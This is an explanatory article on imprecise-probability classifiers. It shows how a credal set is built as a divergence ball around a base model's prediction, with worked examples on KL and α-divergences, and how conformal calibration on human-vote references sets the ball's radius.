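# Imprecise-probability classifiers: building a set of plausible predictions around a model and deriving one prediction from it

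## What does it mean for a classifier to predict a set of distributions?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into a fixed number of classes, such as medical scans into diagnoses. Most classifiers give a best guess and one probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each class. An imprecise-probability classifier gives a set of plausible distributions for each input. The idea comes from imprecise probability, a branch of statistics and philosophy that deals with evidence too limited to support a single exact probability. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to neural networks, whose probabilities are often less reliable than they look.

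### What a single probability vector leaves out

An ordinary neural classifier computes one score for each of its K classes. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a network has to label a photograph as a cat, a fox or a dog, and its scores are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the output is p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The network is called the base model when this single output is the starting point for a set of distributions.

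That vector can arise in very different situations. The photograph may be blurry, so that of a hundred people who look at it, seventy would say cat, twenty fox and ten dog. The 0.7 is then about right, and more training would not change it. Or the photograph may be sharp but show a breed that was missing from the training data. The 0.7 is then an extrapolation, and a second network trained the same way from a different random start might output 0.4.

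Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard names for the two cases. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and no further information removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as knowledge grows. Their example of the aleatoric kind is a coin toss, and their example of the epistemic kind is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer 50%, as for the coin, but can remove the uncertainty by looking the word up in a dictionary.

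The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the classifier has only one feature but can be separated once its designer adds a second. Likewise, a better camera would make some of the "irreducible" uncertainty about the blurry cat photo reducible.

Training a neural network usually means maximum-likelihood fitting, which searches for weights that make the training labels as probable as possible and keeps one set of them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say the resulting model captures aleatoric but no epistemic uncertainty. They reproduce two photographs that EfficientNet, an image classifier, got wrong. It labeled one "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83% and the other "stone wall" with a probability of 88%.

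Summary statistics of p cannot distinguish the blurry cat from the unfamiliar breed, because they depend only on p, which is the same for both. The usual one, Shannon entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. For the cat photograph it is 0.80 in both cases, against a maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

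Averaging over many models does not by itself distinguish ignorance from known chances either. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin of unknown bias. Someone who considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, and averages over them, gets a probability of 1/2 for heads, the same as someone who knows that the coin is fair. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whom they quote, remarked that not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal are different states of knowledge.

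### A point, a region and the whole triangle

A distribution over K classes is a list of K non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is called the probability simplex. For three classes, it is a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one class, and the centre is the uniform distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The distribution p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which gives cat a probability of 0.7, lies nearest the cat corner.

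A credal set is a set of distributions that all count as plausible. Authors usually require it to be closed and convex, where convex means that every weighted average of two members is also a member. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, define two numbers that replace the ordinary probability of an event A, which may be one class or a group of classes. The lower probability is the smallest probability that any member of the set assigns to A, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of A always equals 1 minus the lower probability of "not A".

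Suppose three networks classify the same photograph and output (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and (0.65, 0.15, 0.20). Their average is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The smallest convex set that contains all three is a small triangle inside the simplex. The table gives the lower and upper probabilities of each class for this triangle, for the single point p, and for the whole simplex.

| Credal set | Cat | Fox | Dog | Entropy of members |
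|---|---|---|---|---|
| The point p | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Triangle from three networks | 0.60–0.85 | 0.10–0.35 | 0.05–0.20 | 0.52–0.91 |
| Whole simplex | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1.10 |

*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) shows the same three cases. The point is a precise distribution, with aleatoric but no epistemic uncertainty. The region represents partial knowledge, and the full simplex represents complete ignorance. The paper's rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty is higher when the set is larger, and aleatoric uncertainty is higher when the set is closer to the centre of the simplex. This is slightly too simple because the distributions in a set differ in entropy, as the last column of the table shows. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) therefore treats aleatoric uncertainty as a range of values, which can be summarised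 by its endpoints.

Unlike ordinary probabilities, the lower probabilities of an event and its opposite can add up to less than 1. In the small triangle, "cat" has a lower probability of 0.60 and "not cat" has 0.15, which add up to 0.75. The three networks disagree about how to assign the remaining 0.25. Under a single distribution, the two probabilities must add up to 1, so low confidence in an event forces high confidence in its opposite, even for someone who has hardly any evidence about either. Chau and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of classical probability as a model of belief.

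### Calibration

We can use many labels to check whether a model's probabilities are right on average, even though one label isn't enough to check whether 0.7 was the right probability for one photograph. *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions. The confidence of a prediction is the probability the model assigns to its top class. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of r, the top class is correct for a fraction r of the inputs with confidence r.

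Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this ideal. The tester sorts the test inputs into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of inputs in it. For example, a model classifies 1,000 photographs. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 480 right, an accuracy of 0.80. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.7 and gets 260 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in both bins. An equally underconfident model would have the same ECE, since the differences are absolute. Huang and colleagues found overconfidence in a small language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

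Even a well-calibrated classifier can give the wrong confidence for a single input, such as the cat. Suppose a bin holds 400 photographs, all with confidence 0.7, and the true chance of a correct answer is 0.95 for half of them and 0.45 for the other half. Average accuracy is 0.7, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, yet 0.7 is wrong for every photograph. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case and has little use for its average reliability. A credal set is meant to capture this case-by-case reliability, since it can be wide for one input and narrow for another.

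### Where the idea came from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* begins its history with John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value. The statistician I. J. Good later held that most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval. From the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi developed the version closest to today's classifiers, in which a person's state of belief is a convex set of probability functions. Levi thought that declining to name a number could be the result of clear thinking when the evidence would make any exact number arbitrary. He wanted the set to be convex because weighted averages of two rival opinions are possible compromises between them, although according to the encyclopedia he never clearly explained why only such averages should qualify. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical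 Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* popularized the term "imprecise probabilities" and was long the most complete account of the theory.

Zaffalon (1999), in *A Credal Approach to Naive Classification*, extended the naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features of an input as independent within each class, to credal sets. Zaffalon (2001), in *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier*, showed how to learn this classifier from small or incomplete samples using Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model. The Dirichlet model starts with a set of priors (beliefs held before seeing any data) instead of the usual single prior, and applies Bayes' rule to each.

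With N observations, of which n belong to a class, the probability of the class lies between n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s), where s is a small constant, commonly 1 or 2. With s = 2, seven cats in ten photographs give the interval 0.58 to 0.75, and seven hundred in a thousand give 0.699 to 0.701. The observed frequency is 0.7 in both cases, but the second interval is narrower because it is based on more observations.

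*Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets* (Corani and Zaffalon, 2008) describes a later version of these classifiers that returns every class that no other class dominates. One class dominates another if it is more probable under every distribution in the set. For the small triangle above, cat dominates both alternatives, so the classifier returns only "cat". For the whole simplex, no class dominates another, so it returns all three.

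Neural networks revived the subject because they can fit the same training data in many ways that give different predictions elsewhere, and a single trained network shows none of that disagreement. One remedy is to train several networks and build the set from their outputs, as in the example. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, note that this is hard to justify for very large models, where even one training run takes a lot of compute. They get an interval for each class from one trained model by raising and lowering that class's score as far as the fit to the training data allows. Imprecise training labels are a separate difficulty because, according to *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026), existing credal methods in deep learning all assume precise ones.

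### Sets against distributions over distributions

The main alternative to a credal set is a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over the simplex. It gives a weight to every candidate distribution, whereas a credal set only includes or excludes each one. Bayesian neural networks produce a second-order distribution by keeping a distribution over their parameters. An ensemble of separately trained networks produces a rough one, with equal weight on each member's output.

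Predicting a set avoids the assumptions that come with weighting the candidates. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that one can add a candidate to a set without affecting the others, whereas a distribution's total mass is fixed at 1, so raising one candidate's weight means lowering another's. Even uniform weights carry information. If the side length of a cube is uniformly distributed over an interval, its volume is not, so using a uniform distribution to express ignorance about the length favours some volumes over others. The weights are also hard to learn. Javanmardi and colleagues cite proofs that ordinary labelled data cannot yield second-order probabilities without strong prior assumptions about the epistemic uncertainty.

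There are also good arguments for second-order distributions. In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin imagined three tennis matches. In match A, you know the players are evenly matched. In match B, you have never heard of either player. In match C, you know that one player is far better, but not which. In each match, the natural estimate of the probability that the player serving first wins is 0.5. Credal sets separate A from the others because the set for A shrinks to a point near 0.5. But a convex set that contains both extremes for match C must also contain everything between them, so it looks much like the set for match B. A second-order distribution can distinguish B from C by spreading its weight evenly for B and concentrating it near both extremes for C.

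Another objection, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman take from Daniel Lassiter, is that too large a set prevents learning. If the set contains every possible prior, some of them are so extreme that no finite amount of data moves them, and the set stays as wide as it began. Excluding the extreme priors solves this, but it requires a sharp and somewhat arbitrary border between the priors that are admitted and those that are not.

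*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares credal sets with second-order distributions built from the same network outputs. The second-order distribution gave each output equal weight. The credal set included every distribution that kept each class's probability between the lowest and highest values in those outputs. Wang and colleagues scored three uncertainty measures for each representation on tasks such as detecting inputs unlike the training data. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs had to detect images of house numbers, the best credal measure scored 0.830 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and the best second-order measure 0.817. The worst scored 0.780 and 0.766 respectively. On that task, the choice of measure mattered more than the choice between set and distribution. Across all the tasks, neither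 representation was uniformly better.

### Building a set and reducing it to one distribution

Most methods that start from one base model work in two steps. In the system that Huang and colleagues propose, for example, a small model runs on a device such as a phone, and a much larger one runs in a data centre. The first step builds a credal set around the small model's output p. This set contains every distribution within a fixed divergence of p, where divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. The system uses held-out examples to choose the limit so that the set contains the large model's output at a target rate, such as 90% of the time. The device can already use this set, for example by declining to decide when the set is very large.

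Often, though, a decision needs a single probability for each class. The second step therefore applies a reduction rule, which turns the set into a single distribution. The result depends on the rule. For the triangle from the three networks, averaging over the whole set gives (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the same vector as before, while choosing the member with the highest entropy gives about (0.63, 0.22, 0.15). Both make the cat the most likely class, but their confidence differs, and differences of that size over a whole test set can raise or lower the ECE.

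## How is a set built by drawing a ball around one model's prediction?

In the phone-and-data-centre system described above, Huang and colleagues start from the small model's output p and keep every distribution close enough to it. These distributions form a ball around p. The radius γ sets the ball's size, and the choice of how to measure the difference between two distributions determines its shape, which is rarely round.

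### Measuring the gap between two distributions

The usual measures are f-divergences, which compare q with p through the ratio qₖ/pₖ for each class:

D(q‖p) = Σ pₖ f(qₖ/pₖ)

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) credits f-divergences to Ali and Silvey and to Csiszár. If q equals p, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. Otherwise some ratios are above 1 and others below, but their average, weighted by p, is still 1. The average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so the divergence is at least f(1) = 0.

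Each choice of f gives a different measure. The table shows the values of four of them for q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the running example p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

| Divergence | f(t) | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖p) | t ln t | Σ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ) | 0.092 |
| KL(p‖q) | −ln t | Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ) | 0.085 |
| α-divergence, α = 2 | (t² − 1)/2 | ½ Σ (qₖ − pₖ)²/pₖ | 0.104 |
| Total variation | ½ abs(t − 1) | ½ Σ abs(qₖ − pₖ) | 0.200 |

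The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the best known. For this q, the three terms of KL(q‖p) are 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) = −0.168 for cat, 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.122 for fox and 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.139 for dog. Total variation is easier to interpret, because it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that q and p give to any event. Here that event is "cat", which has probability 0.7 under p and 0.5 under q. Unlike KL, total variation is also symmetric, so swapping p and q doesn't change it.

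The α-divergences form a family with f(t) = (t^α − 1)/(α(α − 1)). Minka (2005) lists its special cases in *Divergence measures and message passing*. The divergence approaches KL(q‖p) as α approaches 1, and KL(p‖q) as α approaches 0. At α = 2 it is half of the chi-square divergence, and at α = ½ it is a version of the Hellinger distance. Minka warns that authors define α in different ways, so the same value can refer to different divergences in two papers. Statisticians also call the family the Cressie–Read divergences. The Cressie–Read version of f in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) has an extra term proportional to t − 1, which adds nothing to the sum because the ratios average to 1.

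### The ball

The credal set is the divergence ball, the set of all distributions q with D(q‖p) ≤ γ. Huang and colleagues use one γ for every input, and the next section explains how they choose it. With KL(q‖p) and γ = 0.1, the ball contains (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), whose divergence is 0.092, but not (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), whose divergence is 0.192.

The ball is always convex. Each term pₖ f(qₖ/pₖ) is convex in qₖ, so the sum is convex in q. The divergence of a weighted average of two distributions is therefore at most the weighted average of their divergences. If both distributions are within γ, so is any weighted average of them. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives the stronger result that f-divergences are jointly convex in both arguments.

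The outputs of the three networks from the earlier example have KL divergences from p of 0.061, 0.069 and 0.047, so all three lie within the ball. Because the ball is convex, checking these three points is enough to show that it contains the whole triangle between them. The ball is larger than the triangle, though building it took only one network.

### An interval for each class

The lower and upper probabilities of a class can be found by solving a two-class problem instead of searching over all K probabilities.

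Suppose we fix the probability of cat at t = 0.485 and ask how close to p the rest of the distribution can be. The other two classes must share the remaining 0.515. In p, fox is twice as likely as dog. If we keep that proportion, q is (0.485, 0.343, 0.172) and its divergence is 0.100. If we give everything to fox, q is (0.485, 0.515, 0) and its divergence is 0.309. The proportional split is always the cheapest, again by Jensen's inequality, because it makes the ratio qⱼ/pⱼ the same for all the other classes. The smallest divergence for a given t is therefore

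pₖ f(t/pₖ) + (1 − pₖ) f((1 − t)/(1 − pₖ))

This is the divergence between two distributions over two outcomes, "class k" and "anything else". *Fano's inequality for random variables* derives the same two-outcome bound from the data-processing inequality, which says that merging outcomes never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. *Robust Validation* (2020) uses a similar reduction to find worst-case quantiles over a ball.

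For KL(q‖p), the ends of the interval are the two values of t that solve

t ln(t/pₖ) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − pₖ)) = γ

With γ = 0.1, the intervals are about [0.485, 0.887] for cat, [0.046, 0.395] for fox and [0.001, 0.257] for dog. The distribution that gives cat its highest probability is about (0.887, 0.075, 0.038). The same equation works for a group of classes, with the group's total probability in place of pₖ. For example, the lower probability of "cat or fox" is 0.743, which is 1 minus the upper probability of dog.

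The intervals are asymmetric around the base probabilities. Cat's probability can fall by 0.215 but rise by only 0.187, while fox's can rise by 0.195 but fall by only 0.154. Dog's can fall almost to 0. Removing a class and scaling up the others in proportion gives a divergence of −ln(1 − pₖ), which for dog is 0.105, just over the limit. Any class with a base probability below 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 0.095, has a lower probability of 0.

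Both ends of an interval rise with pₖ. If the base model gave a class slightly more probability, the old lower end would be further below pₖ, so its divergence would exceed γ and the end would have to move up. The old upper end would be closer to pₖ, so its divergence would fall below γ and the end could move up too. The derivative of the left-hand side of the equation with respect to pₖ is (pₖ − t)/(pₖ(1 − pₖ)), which is positive for t below pₖ and negative for t above it. The argument holds for every convex f, except that an end that has reached 0 or 1 may stay there. The classes therefore have the same order whether they are ranked by lower end, upper end or pₖ.

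In the running example, the intervals for cat and fox do not overlap, since cat's lowest probability (0.485) is higher than fox's highest (0.395). Cat is the most likely class under every distribution in the ball, so it dominates the other two classes in the sense of Corani and Zaffalon. Choosing a single distribution from the ball can therefore change the confidence but not the label.

All these intervals depend on the input only through p. The blurry cat and the unfamiliar breed both produced (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so with a fixed γ they get the same ball. The ball changes when the output does. For p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the top class has the interval [0.891, 1], about a quarter as wide as the interval for cat. A confident base model therefore gets a narrow interval even when it is wrong. A fixed-radius ball reflects how far the base model tends to be from the reference distribution over many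 inputs, and gives no separate evidence about whether the model's prediction is reliable for a particular input.

### Which way round to put KL

Swapping the arguments of an f-divergence gives another f-divergence, with f(t) replaced by t f(1/t) (*On the Equivalence of f-Divergence Balls and Density Bands in Robust Detection*, 2018). For example, t ln t becomes −ln t. The new function is still convex, and the two-class reduction still applies. In Minka's family, the swap changes α to 1 − α.

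The two divergences differ mainly in how they treat classes to which the base model gives almost no probability. In KL(q‖p), the term for a class is qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ), which grows without limit as pₖ approaches 0 while qₖ stays fixed. If pₖ is exactly 0, no member of the ball can give that class any probability, however large γ is. In KL(p‖q), the term is pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), which vanishes as pₖ approaches 0 while qₖ stays fixed. Raising qₖ then increases the divergence only by lowering the probabilities of the other classes.

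Suppose the base model outputs (0.7, 0.3, 0). Under KL(q‖p), every member of the ball assigns dog a probability of 0. Under KL(p‖q) with γ = 0.1, members can assign dog a probability of up to 1 − e^(−0.1), again about 0.095.

The pattern reverses at the bottom of the interval. KL(p‖q) is infinite if q gives 0 to a class with positive probability under p, so every such class has a positive lower probability. KL(q‖p) can stay finite in that case, which is why the probability of dog can fall almost to 0 in the running example. Minka calls divergences like KL(q‖p) zero-forcing, because a zero in p forces a zero in q, and divergences like KL(p‖q) inclusive.

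A softmax output is never exactly 0, apart from numerical rounding, so the practical question is what happens to very small probabilities. Suppose the base model gives a class a probability of one in a million. With γ = 0.1, that probability can rise to 0.012 under KL(q‖p), which is 12,000 times its base value but still small, and to 0.095 under KL(p‖q).

Whether that is good depends on the base model's mistakes. Suppose there are two classes, and the second has probability one in a million under the base model but 0.9 under the reference distribution. The reference is at a distance of 12.1 from p under KL(q‖p) and 2.3 under KL(p‖q). Neither ball includes it at γ = 0.1, but the KL(q‖p) ball would need a far larger radius to do so. KL(q‖p) therefore suits a base model that is usually right when it rules out a class. If the model often confidently rules out the correct class, KL(p‖q) works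 better.

### What a larger α does

Huang and colleagues use the α-divergence with q first, so α = 1 gives KL(q‖p). For α above 1, *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* gives a convenient form of the condition for belonging to the ball:

Σ pₖ (qₖ/pₖ)^α ≤ 1 + α(α − 1)γ

Each ratio is now raised to the power α, so a single large ratio can violate the condition. A class with a tiny pₖ has a large ratio whenever q gives it noticeable probability. The table gives the class intervals at γ = 0.1 for several values of α. Its last column shows the highest probability any member can give to a class with a base probability of one in a million.

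| α | Cat | Fox | Dog | One-in-a-million class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, or KL(p‖q) | 0.479–0.871 | 0.065–0.410 | 0.017–0.282 | 0.095 |
| 1, or KL(q‖p) | 0.485–0.887 | 0.046–0.395 | 0.001–0.257 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.495–0.905 | 0.021–0.379 | 0–0.234 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.530–0.936 | 0–0.336 | 0–0.190 | 0.00002 |

As α grows, the ball shifts toward the classes that the base model favours. Cat's interval moves up, while both ends of the intervals for fox and dog move down. Huang and colleagues describe the effect as forcing the support of q, meaning the classes to which it gives any probability, not to exceed the support of p. But a zero in p already forces a zero in q at α = 1. As α rises above 1, larger probabilities in p begin to act almost like zeros. At α = 5, a probability of one in a million has nearly the same effect as zero.

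A divergence of 0.1 means something different for each α, so the rows do not compare balls of equivalent size. If γ stays fixed as α grows, the ball eventually shrinks to the single point p. At α = 100, the probability of dog cannot exceed about 0.11. Huang and colleagues recompute γ for every α so that the set still contains the large model's output at the target rate. The new radius offsets much of the shrinking, so the sliding is the part of the effect that matters.

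### Older neighbourhoods with straight sides

Robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when their assumptions are slightly wrong, used sets like these long before they were applied to neural networks. Researchers in imprecise probability call them distortion models. In *Distortions of imprecise probabilities*, Nieto-Barba, Montes and Miranda define such a set using a probability measure, a function that compares probability measures and a distortion factor δ. The set contains every probability measure within δ of the original, as measured by that function. The KL ball is one example, and Montes (2023) analysed it as a distortion model. Comparing it with three older models shows what is special about it.

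The ε-contamination model contains every mixture (1 − ε)p + εr, where r can be any distribution. It fits cases where a share ε of the data comes from an unknown source. Caprio (2024) recalls in *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* that the lower probability of any event A other than the certain event is (1 − ε)p(A).

The pari-mutuel model comes from betting. It sets the upper probability of an event A to (1 + δ)p(A), capped at 1. Miranda's lecture *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions* (2025) lists "the fee taken by the betting house" among the possible meanings of the distortion factor δ.

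The total-variation model is the ball for the total variation distance. Its lower probability is p(A) − δ, or 0 if that is negative.

| Set around p (ε, δ or γ = 0.1) | Cat | Fox | Dog | Shape for three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination | 0.63–0.73 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.09–0.19 | Triangle |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.67–0.77 | 0.12–0.22 | 0.01–0.11 | Upside-down triangle |
| Total variation | 0.60–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 | 0–0.20 | Hexagon |
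| KL(q‖p) ball | 0.485–0.887 | 0.046–0.395 | 0.001–0.257 | Smooth curve |

In the three older models, contamination, pari-mutuel and total variation, the lower probability of an event A is b·p(A) + a, cut off at 0. Contamination has a = 0 and b below 1, pari-mutuel has a = −δ and b = 1 + δ, and total variation has a = −δ and b = 1. *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures* (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2019) studied the general family, and *Vertical Barrier Models as Unified Distortions* (Miranda, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2023) treats all three models as cases of this form.

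As a result, the width of a class interval in these models is the same for every class, unless an end reaches 0 or 1. In the table it is 0.1 under contamination and pari-mutuel, and 0.2 under total variation. The KL ball's intervals are wider where the base model is undecided and narrower where it is nearly certain. Their widths are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.26, and 0.012 for a class with a probability of one in a million.

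The probability of an event is a linear function of q, so its minimum and maximum over a convex set can be found by checking only the set's corners, or extreme points, which are the members that are not a mixture of two other members. Miranda and colleagues show that contamination gives at most K such points, and that total variation gives a maximum of K(K − 1) if every class has a positive lower probability. With a thousand classes, these limits are 1,000 and 999,000, respectively. The edge of a KL ball is curved, as *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) notes for a set of the same kind, so the ball has infinitely many extreme points and they can't all be listed. This hardly matters for class intervals, since the two-class reduction avoids the need for a list.

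The older models also differ on classes with zero base probability. The probability of such a class can rise to ε under contamination and to δ under total variation, but it stays at 0 under pari-mutuel, because (1 + δ) × 0 = 0, as it does under KL(q‖p). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods that plan for the worst distribution in a set, reports that most work on total variation uses a restricted version, which excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero base probability.

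Javanmardi and colleagues apply the same idea to classifiers with a choice of distances, including total variation. With total variation, their set for the cat photograph is the hexagon in the table, and they also set its radius from held-out examples. The builder of the set can therefore choose between straight sides, which give simple formulas, and a curved edge, which adapts the interval to the base probability.

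### Computing the intervals, and what they leave out

Huang and colleagues represent the ball by a finite list of distributions and take each class's smallest and largest probability in the list. They suggest building the list by grid search, which places evenly spaced points over the simplex and keeps those within γ of p, or by importance sampling, which draws random candidates, more often from important regions, and reweights them.

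For three classes, a grid works well. With steps of 0.01 there are 5,151 points to check, and the intervals for the running example are [0.49, 0.88], [0.05, 0.39] and [0.01, 0.25]. Each interval is slightly too narrow, because its true ends almost always lie between grid points. With ten classes, the same step size would require about 4.3 trillion points. Huang and colleagues did not face this problem because their experiments had only three classes. Random sampling needs fewer points, but with many classes few samples land near the ends of an interval, so the result is again too narrow.

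The two-class reduction avoids both problems. The divergence rises steadily as t moves away from pₖ, so each end can be found by bisection, which halves the range of possible values at every step. Twenty steps locate an end to within about one millionth. A thousand classes have 2,000 ends, which take 40,000 evaluations of a short formula, a negligible amount of computation next to running the network. *Robust Validation* solves its own one-parameter problem with a similar binary search. Some divergences need no search. At α = 2, for example, the ends are pₖ ± √(2γpₖ(1 − pₖ)), cut off at 0 and 1.

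The intervals are easy to compute, but the box, meaning the set of all distributions whose class probabilities lie inside them, is larger than the ball. A distribution in the ball can reach the end of one interval only at the full radius, so a distribution at the ends of two intervals at once is usually outside the ball. For example, (0.485, 0.258, 0.257) has the lowest allowed probability for cat and the highest for dog. Every class is within its interval, but the divergence from p is 0.130, which exceeds the radius. The distribution (0.887, 0.112, 0.001) is also in the box, and its divergence is 0.140.

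The extra distributions can change a decision. If γ is 0.15, cat's lower probability is 0.436 and fox's upper probability is 0.442, so the two intervals overlap. The box contains distributions that rank fox above cat, such as (0.436, 0.442, 0.122). The ball contains none, because the closest distribution to p in which the two classes tie, about (0.441, 0.441, 0.118), has a divergence of 0.164, which is more than γ. A classifier that returns every undominated class would therefore answer "cat" from the ball and "cat or fox" from the box.

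Lower probabilities for every event would not always recover the original set. In the same lecture, Miranda shows two different sets of distributions with identical lower probabilities. Keeping only the intervals therefore replaces the ball with a larger set, which affects any later step that uses only those intervals, including a reduction rule.

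## How is the radius of the ball chosen?

The examples so far used an arbitrary radius, γ = 0.1. If γ is too small, the ball usually misses the distribution it should contain, and if it is too large, the ball holds so many distributions that it is of little use. Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, point out that some researchers assume that the true distribution lies in their credal set. Conformal calibration instead compares the base model with reference distributions on held-out examples and picks a radius that would have been large enough for most of those examples.

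### The recipe

The method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that builds sets with a guaranteed rate of containing the target. The target is usually a label or a number. Javanmardi and colleagues made it a whole distribution over the classes. The steps are:

1. Set aside n inputs that played no part in training the base model, and obtain a reference distribution rᵢ for each.
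2. Run the base model on each input and compute the score sᵢ = D(rᵢ‖pᵢ), with the same divergence and the same order of arguments as in the ball.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a miscoverage rate ε, the share of inputs for which the set may miss the reference, and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score as γ. The brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose the base model outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for a held-out photograph whose reference is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Its KL score is 0.092, as in the earlier table. After adding eight more photographs, the sorted scores, rounded to two decimals, are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.31. With ε = 0.2, the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so γ is 0.10. With ε = 0.1, the rank is 9, so γ rises to 0.31. The interval for cat in the running example widens from 0.49–0.89 to 0.32–0.99 because the base model did badly on one photograph.

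A larger calibration set makes the radius depend less on single examples. With n = 500 and ε = 0.1, the rank is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, rounded up to 451, so 49 scores lie above the chosen one.

If the calibration set is too small, the radius is infinite and the set of plausible predictions is the whole simplex. With n = 8 and ε = 0.1, for example, the rank is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, but there are only eight scores. A finite radius requires at least 1/ε − 1 calibration examples, which is 9 for ε = 0.1, 19 for ε = 0.05 and 99 for ε = 0.01.

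### Why the set contains the reference 90% of the time

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally probable. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this condition.

The new input's score can't be computed because its reference is unknown, but exchangeability makes it equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 501 when added to the 500 calibration scores. The reference lies inside the ball exactly when this score is at most γ, which means a rank of 451 or lower. The probability of that is 451/501, or 0.9002. Setting γ to the 450th score would give 450/501, or 0.898, just short of the target, which is why the formula uses n + 1 and rounds up. Ties between scores can only raise the probability.

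This argument holds regardless of the quality of the base model or the choice of divergence. A poor model has large scores and therefore gets a large radius. But the calibration inputs must stay out of the training data. A network usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so the calibration scores would be too low and the new score would rank above 451 too often. The argument also fails if the inputs change after calibration, for example when the phone gets a new camera.

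### An average over inputs and over calibration sets

The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all inputs. Suppose nine in ten photographs are easy, and the ball contains the reference for 98% of them. Coverage on the remaining tenth could then be as low as 18% and the guarantee would still hold, since 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90. If the hard tenth consists of unfamiliar breeds, the ball misses the reference for most of the inputs where it would be most useful.

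The average also runs over calibration sets, as Caprio and colleagues note. A single calibration set gives one γ, whose long-run coverage may be above or below the target. If the scores have no ties, that coverage follows a beta distribution. With n = 500 and ε = 0.1, its mean is 0.900 and its standard deviation is 0.013, so most calibration sets give a coverage between 0.88 and 0.92. With n = 9, the mean is still 0.9, but one calibration set in ten gives a coverage below 0.77.

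### Human votes as references

A reference distribution is harder to obtain than a label. Javanmardi and colleagues took theirs from ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence may entail the second, contradict it or do neither. An earlier panel of five annotators had disagreed on each pair, and a hundred people then labelled it. The reference distribution is the share of those hundred votes that each label received.

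The experiment used 3,113 pairs, split at random ten times. Each split used 500 pairs for calibration, 500 for testing and the rest to train a small network on top of an existing language model. The researchers compared five scores: total variation, KL(r‖p), the Wasserstein distance (which measures how much probability has to move, and how far), 1 minus the inner product Σ rₖpₖ, and a score based on a second-order distribution. At miscoverage rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, average coverage over the ten splits matched or exceeded the target.

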